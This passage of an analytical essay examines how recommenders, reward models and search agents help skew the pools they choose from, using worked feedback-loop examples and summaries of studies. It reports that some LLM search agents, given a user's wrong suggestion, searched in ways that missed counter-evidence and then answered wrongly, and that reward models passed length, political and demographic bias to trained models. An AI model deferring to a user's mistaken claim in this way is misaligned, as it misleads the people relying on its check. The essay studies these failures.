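But Article 40 doesn't make a company create those logs. A provider can ask the regulator to amend a request if it has no access to the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, and it then has to propose an alternative. Another part of Article 40 gives researchers access to data already public on the service, which would include a citation in a public answer but not the pages the model rejected. Article 40 doesn't require an AI search service to share anything unless the Commission has designated it, either separately or as part of a larger service.

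## What if the selector helps to make its own pool?

An operator with a full log of retrieved and rejected pages can separate the selector's effect from the pool's for each logged answer. But the selector's earlier choices may have shaped those pools, so part of what looks like a pool effect may come from the selector.

### The same choice, four times over

Suppose each round's output becomes the next round's pool, as when a shop restocks in proportion to what it sold. Group 1 starts with half of the pool, and the selector gives its items 1.5 times the weight of group 2's, so each round multiplies group 1's odds by 1.5:

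| Round | Group 1's share of the pool | Its share of the output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 0.771 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 0.835 | 0.064 |

An auditor who arrives in the fourth round and uses an even split as the baseline finds a skew of 0.335. From that round alone, the auditor would attribute 0.271 of the skew to the pool and 0.064 to the selector, although the selector caused all of it. By the tenth round, group 1 makes up 97.5% of the pool and 98.3% of the output, so the selector looks almost neutral by the time group 2 has nearly disappeared.

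Log-odds give the correct weight of 1.5 in every round, but in the fourth round they still attribute three quarters of the accumulated skew to the pool. The single-round swap has the same weakness because it starts from the existing pool.

Real pools rarely consist entirely of past output. If half of each new pool is fresh supply, evenly split between the groups, the skew stops growing when the pool is 59% group 1 and the output is 69%. With only 10% fresh supply, the pool settles at 87% group 1 and the output at 91%.

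### Exposure, clicks and training data

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which recommenders train on people's responses to earlier recommendations. The selector's weight can therefore change along with the pool.

Suppose two songs are each played 10% of the time they are shown. If the system shows the first song 1,000 times and the second 100 times, its log will contain 100 plays of the first and 10 of the second, and a model trained on the raw counts will estimate that the first is ten times as popular. A song's share of plays also depends on the songs shown beside it. In a conditional logit, a song with a weight of 1 gets half of the plays when the three songs beside it have weights of 1/3 each, but only a tenth when they have weights of 3 each.

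*The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024) separates these two influences with an experiment. In an online survey, each participant made 40 choices, each among four educational courses from a catalogue of 100. A quarter of the choice sets were more likely than the rest to include one of five selected courses. The researchers used the answers to compile pairs of datasets that differed only in how often those five courses had appeared, or only in whether the courses shown with them were popular. They then tested recommendations for people whose own choices in the half of the catalogue containing those five courses were not in the training data, so any difference came from what the survey had shown to other people. According to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, earlier work found that how often a course is shown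 and which courses it is shown with both bias later recommendations. That work also found that discrete choice models, the family that includes the conditional logit, reduce both biases.

Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, studied two skews that often occur together in ratings of books, films, local businesses and restaurants. Popular items get most of the ratings (in the film data, 20% of the films have about 65% of them), and they also get most of the high ratings. To isolate the second skew, the team kept the number of ratings for each item fixed and changed the most popular items' highest ratings to the lowest possible rating. As they did this to more items, the recommendations covered more of the catalogue and spread exposure more evenly. The skew in high ratings therefore makes exposure more unequal than the skew in popularity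 alone would. However, changing a 5 to a 1 is drastic, because it makes well-liked films look disliked instead of just removing their advantage.

A milder change replaces each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, so a 4 counts for more on an item that mostly gets 2s. This discards information, since an item that everyone rated 1 gets the same percentiles as one that everyone rated 5. Across six algorithms and four datasets, exposure almost always became more equal, usually with little loss of accuracy and sometimes with a gain. The change also improved the pool for a later re-ranker. On the film data, a re-ranker that chose ten films from only 20 candidates gave better-ordered and more equal results after the change than one that chose from 100 candidates before it. Equality was still very low, at 0.05 after the change and 0.006 before it, on a scale where 1 is perfectly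 equal. Mansoury and colleagues trained each model once, so they measured how a skew passes from data to exposure but not how it grows when the cycle repeats.

Suppliers also respond to the selector's choices. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, distinguish bias in the algorithm from bias in the data and describe how feedback between them can amplify both. They argue, without a formal model, that this can raise barriers to entry and reduce variety. If a supplier gives up because nobody sees its products, those products leave the inventory, and even a neutral selector can no longer choose them.

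### An agent that words its own searches

A search agent can skew its pool within a single task. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this in invented worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents, with questions such as who wrote a fictional set of tables. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The question, the documents and the keyword search stayed the same, so only the agent's queries could change the search results. Each search returned up to three documents, and the agent could make at most eight calls to search or open documents.

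The table shows how much the wrong suggestion reduced three things, in percentage points. Counter-evidence means documents that support the correct answer.

| Model | Trials where counter-evidence came up | Trials where the agent opened it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
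| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The wrong suggestion hurt the two GPT models mainly through its effect on the pool. Given the suggestion, Luna opened counter-evidence in only 41 of 200 trials, but when it did, it rarely followed the suggestion. Qwen3-Next usually found the counter-evidence but didn't open it. Haiku opened it about as often as it did without the suggestion, but answered wrongly more often. The suggestion had no detectable effect on three Claude models, Opus 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

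An auditor who saw only Luna's search results and answers would blame the documents. Yet the smaller pool doesn't prove that Luna preferred the suggested answer. If an agent types a name into a keyword search, documents with that name come up whether the agent believes the suggestion or wants to test it. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't tell these two motives apart. A search tool that matches meaning instead of words might produce a smaller effect.

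Earlier results can also affect later queries. In another test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a ready-made record of ten dead-end searches and measured how often they then switched to a productive line of search. Without a record, Qwen3-Next switched in every trial. It switched in 87% of trials with an equally long record of irrelevant searches and in 23.5% with the dead-end record, so the record's length explains only a small part of the drop. Most of the other models switched between 4 and 17 percentage points less often with the dead-end record than with the irrelevant one.

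### Answers written by one model and ranked by another

Developers often have a language model write several answers and a *reward model*, trained on people's preferences between answers, pick the best. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edited a reward model to weaken its response to superficial features such as length. They kept the candidate answers fixed while changing the reward model, and repeated the test with answers from two generators. With 16 candidates per prompt, a separate model judged this share of the chosen answers to be needlessly wordy:

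| Generator | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 57% |

Changing the reward model shifted the result by 10 to 13 points, and changing the generator shifted it by 2 to 5. After the edit, more than half of the chosen answers were still wordy. A random pick from the same candidates would show how much of that wordiness comes from the generators, but the published table doesn't include one.

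A selector helps to make its own pool when developers train the generator on the answers that the reward model picked. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested one round of this. They held the prompts, candidate answers and training method fixed, and changed only how much the reward favoured conservative or liberal arguments. For each version of the reward, they trained a model on the highest-scoring answers. The more the reward favoured conservative arguments, the more conservative the trained models' answers became, even on political topics that were not in the training data.

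They also added gender bias to the preference labels behind some reward models. Models trained on answers chosen by standard reward models then recommended more stereotyped jobs, and the bias carried over to film recommendations. Reward models built from a fixed list of scored behaviours passed on much less of the bias. In both experiments, the generator picked up the selector's bias. If the trained model supplies the next pool of candidates, an auditor will find that bias in the pool before any ranking takes place.

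A reward model can also give higher scores to answers that fit the person described in the prompt. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's race or gender and had a reward model score the same answer under both. Answers written for the white version scored 0.331 higher under the white prompt than under the Black one, and answers written for the Black version scored 0.153 higher under the white prompt. The average of these two gaps, 0.242, is the model's constant preference for the white prompt. Half the difference between them, 0.089, is the bonus an answer gets when scored under the prompt it was written for. For gender, this bonus was about 0.15.

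The constant part has no effect when training compares answers only within one prompt. The bonus does affect training, because it rewards the generator for answering different groups differently. Demir and colleagues found that ordinary training of this kind widened the differences in answer quality between groups, though it raised average quality.

### Machine-written text in the corpus

Language models also add text to the corpora that retrievers search. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether retrievers favour such text. Their two corpora, one of scientific abstracts and one for general questions, contained every passage twice, once as a person wrote it and once as the language model Llama 2 had reworded it. They kept the corpora fixed and compared retrievers at different stages of training. For the retriever Contriever,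 the results before and after training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions with labelled passages, were:

| Corpus and stage | Human version first | Machine version first | Weight on the machine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before | 27.7% | 22.7% | 0.82 |
| Science, after | 24.0% | 31.0% | 1.29 |
| General, before | 23.5% | 19.6% | 0.83 |
| General, after | 25.9% | 32.5% | 1.25 |

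The percentages are scores for the top result, roughly the share of questions for which that version of a relevant passage came first. Since the corpus contains equal numbers of both versions, the ratio of the two figures gives the weight directly. (The paper's own index of preference comes out at twice what its printed formula gives, so the plain scores are safer to use.)

The preference for machine-written text therefore isn't built into this type of retriever. Xion and Nejdl overstate slightly when they say that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text. E5 already had a weight of about 3.8 on the machine versions of the scientific abstracts, and the training reduced it to 1.5. But the retrievers did tend to favour machine-written text after training, whatever their preference had been before.

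An earlier explanation was that retrievers favour text that a language model can easily predict. Xion and Nejdl tested this with predictability scores from the retrievers, and the scores matched relevance little better than chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that retrievers learn a shortcut from surface features of the passages labelled relevant, and that this shortcut favours machine-written text.

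Training a retriever on machine-written passages gave it a pronounced preference for them, much as further training on one tool's text raised that tool's share of an agent's calls. A loop could therefore form if machine-written pages enter both the corpus and the next retriever's training data. Language models that choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions could reinforce the loop at the next stage. The experiment doesn't show how fast such a loop would run on the web, because it used a fixed corpus with equal numbers of machine-written and human-written passages.

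### Remedies and their limits

For a search agent, the auditor can keep the queries the same across runs. In Xiao and Yu's test, this would mean running Luna with the user's wrong suggestion but giving it the search results from its run without the suggestion. Any remaining loss of accuracy would come from how Luna uses the evidence. However, agents usually write each query in response to earlier results, so a fixed list may stop making sense after a few steps.

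Fixing the pool can also remove the behaviour that the auditor wants to measure. When Xiao and Yu put a document supporting a wrong answer first in the search results, Opus 5 gave that answer 26 percentage points more often than when the correct document came first. When they instead supplied all the evidence in full, as an audit with a fixed set of full texts would, the order had no measured effect. The second test also shuffled the other documents, so the comparison isn't exact. In the search test, Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it had opened the correct document, so its errors came from leaving that document unopened.

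For generated answers, the auditor can test every combination of several generators and rankers. Sometimes the choice of ranker matters little. In *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025), three models scored the same 11,020 candidate answers, and the accuracy of the chosen answers varied only from 52.4% to 53.5%, against 43.7% for a random pick. Testing every combination takes a lot of computation. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested just one pairing of models from different companies and left the full matrix to future work. This method also ignores how the generators were trained, so if a ranker helped to train one of them, that ranker's past influence counts as a pool effect.

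A recommender can show randomly chosen items in a small share of its traffic. Clicks on these items don't depend on what the selector would have shown, so they are a fairer basis for training and testing it. But *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) warns that random exposure costs revenue and yields little data. It also finds that how well a model's top few picks score on such data is only weakly related to how well its top few picks from the whole catalogue score. Random exposure also can't include products whose makers have already left.

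Tests that split only the users miss changes in the inventory, as the feed experiments on social media do, so *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) splits the items as well. For example, the system might try out a 5% slice of the items on 5% of users. The researchers then count how many of those items attract an audience over seven days and over three months. *Online Matching* (2023) applied a similar design to about ten million new videos, split into ten slices, with 6% of user traffic for each experiment. More videos attracted an audience, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. The system used an algorithm to explore new videos, which probably reduces engagement less than showing random items from the whole catalogue would.

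To trace the selector's effect over time, the operator has to save the pool and the output of each round. In the four-round example, the saved figures show that every pool equals the previous output, so the selector caused the whole change. In a real system, outside events and new suppliers also change the pool, so the operator needs a comparison group in which the selector's output doesn't feed back, to separate their effects from the selector's. If the records begin only in the third round, when the pool is already 69.2% group 1, the change the selector made in the first two rounds looks like part of the original pool.

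### Does the history of a pool matter?

For repair, what matters most is whether the loop is still running. Suppose an operator steps in just before the fourth round, when the pool is 77.1% group 1:

| Action | Group 1's output in round 4 | In round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 83.5% | 94.5% |
| Make the selector neutral | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Rebalance the pool once | 60.0% | 83.5% |
| Do both | 50.0% | 50.0% |

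Based on the snapshot, the operator would rebalance the pool. At first this works much better than making the selector neutral, but after three more rounds the skew returns to its previous level. A neutral selector stops the skew from growing but leaves the existing skew in place. The operator needs both repairs, or a selector that favours group 2 for a while.

Suppose a second shop has the same pool and selector, but its pool is skewed because most of its suppliers belong to group 1, and past sales don't affect what they offer. Either repair would have the same immediate effect as in the first shop, but if the second shop recruits suppliers from group 2, its pool stays balanced. Knowing a pool's history helps an operator choose a repair because it helps to distinguish these two cases. An operator who already knows how the pool will respond doesn't need to know what skewed it.

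Responsibility does depend on how the skew arose. Only the second shop can fairly say that it chose from a skewed supply, because the first created the skew. But an operator can cause a skew without being to blame for it. Fletcher and colleagues argue that recommenders can harm competition among suppliers even when a platform is trying to serve its users. It seems reasonable to judge an operator more harshly if it recorded the drift from round to round and carried on than if it had no way of seeing it.

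With the search agents, the user made a wrong suggestion, the model wrote the queries and the search tool matched the words. All three contributed to Luna's poor pool. But three Claude models received the same suggestions and used the same search tool without a detectable loss, so the failure was avoidable. Because the user had also asked the agent to check, most of the responsibility belongs with Luna's developer.
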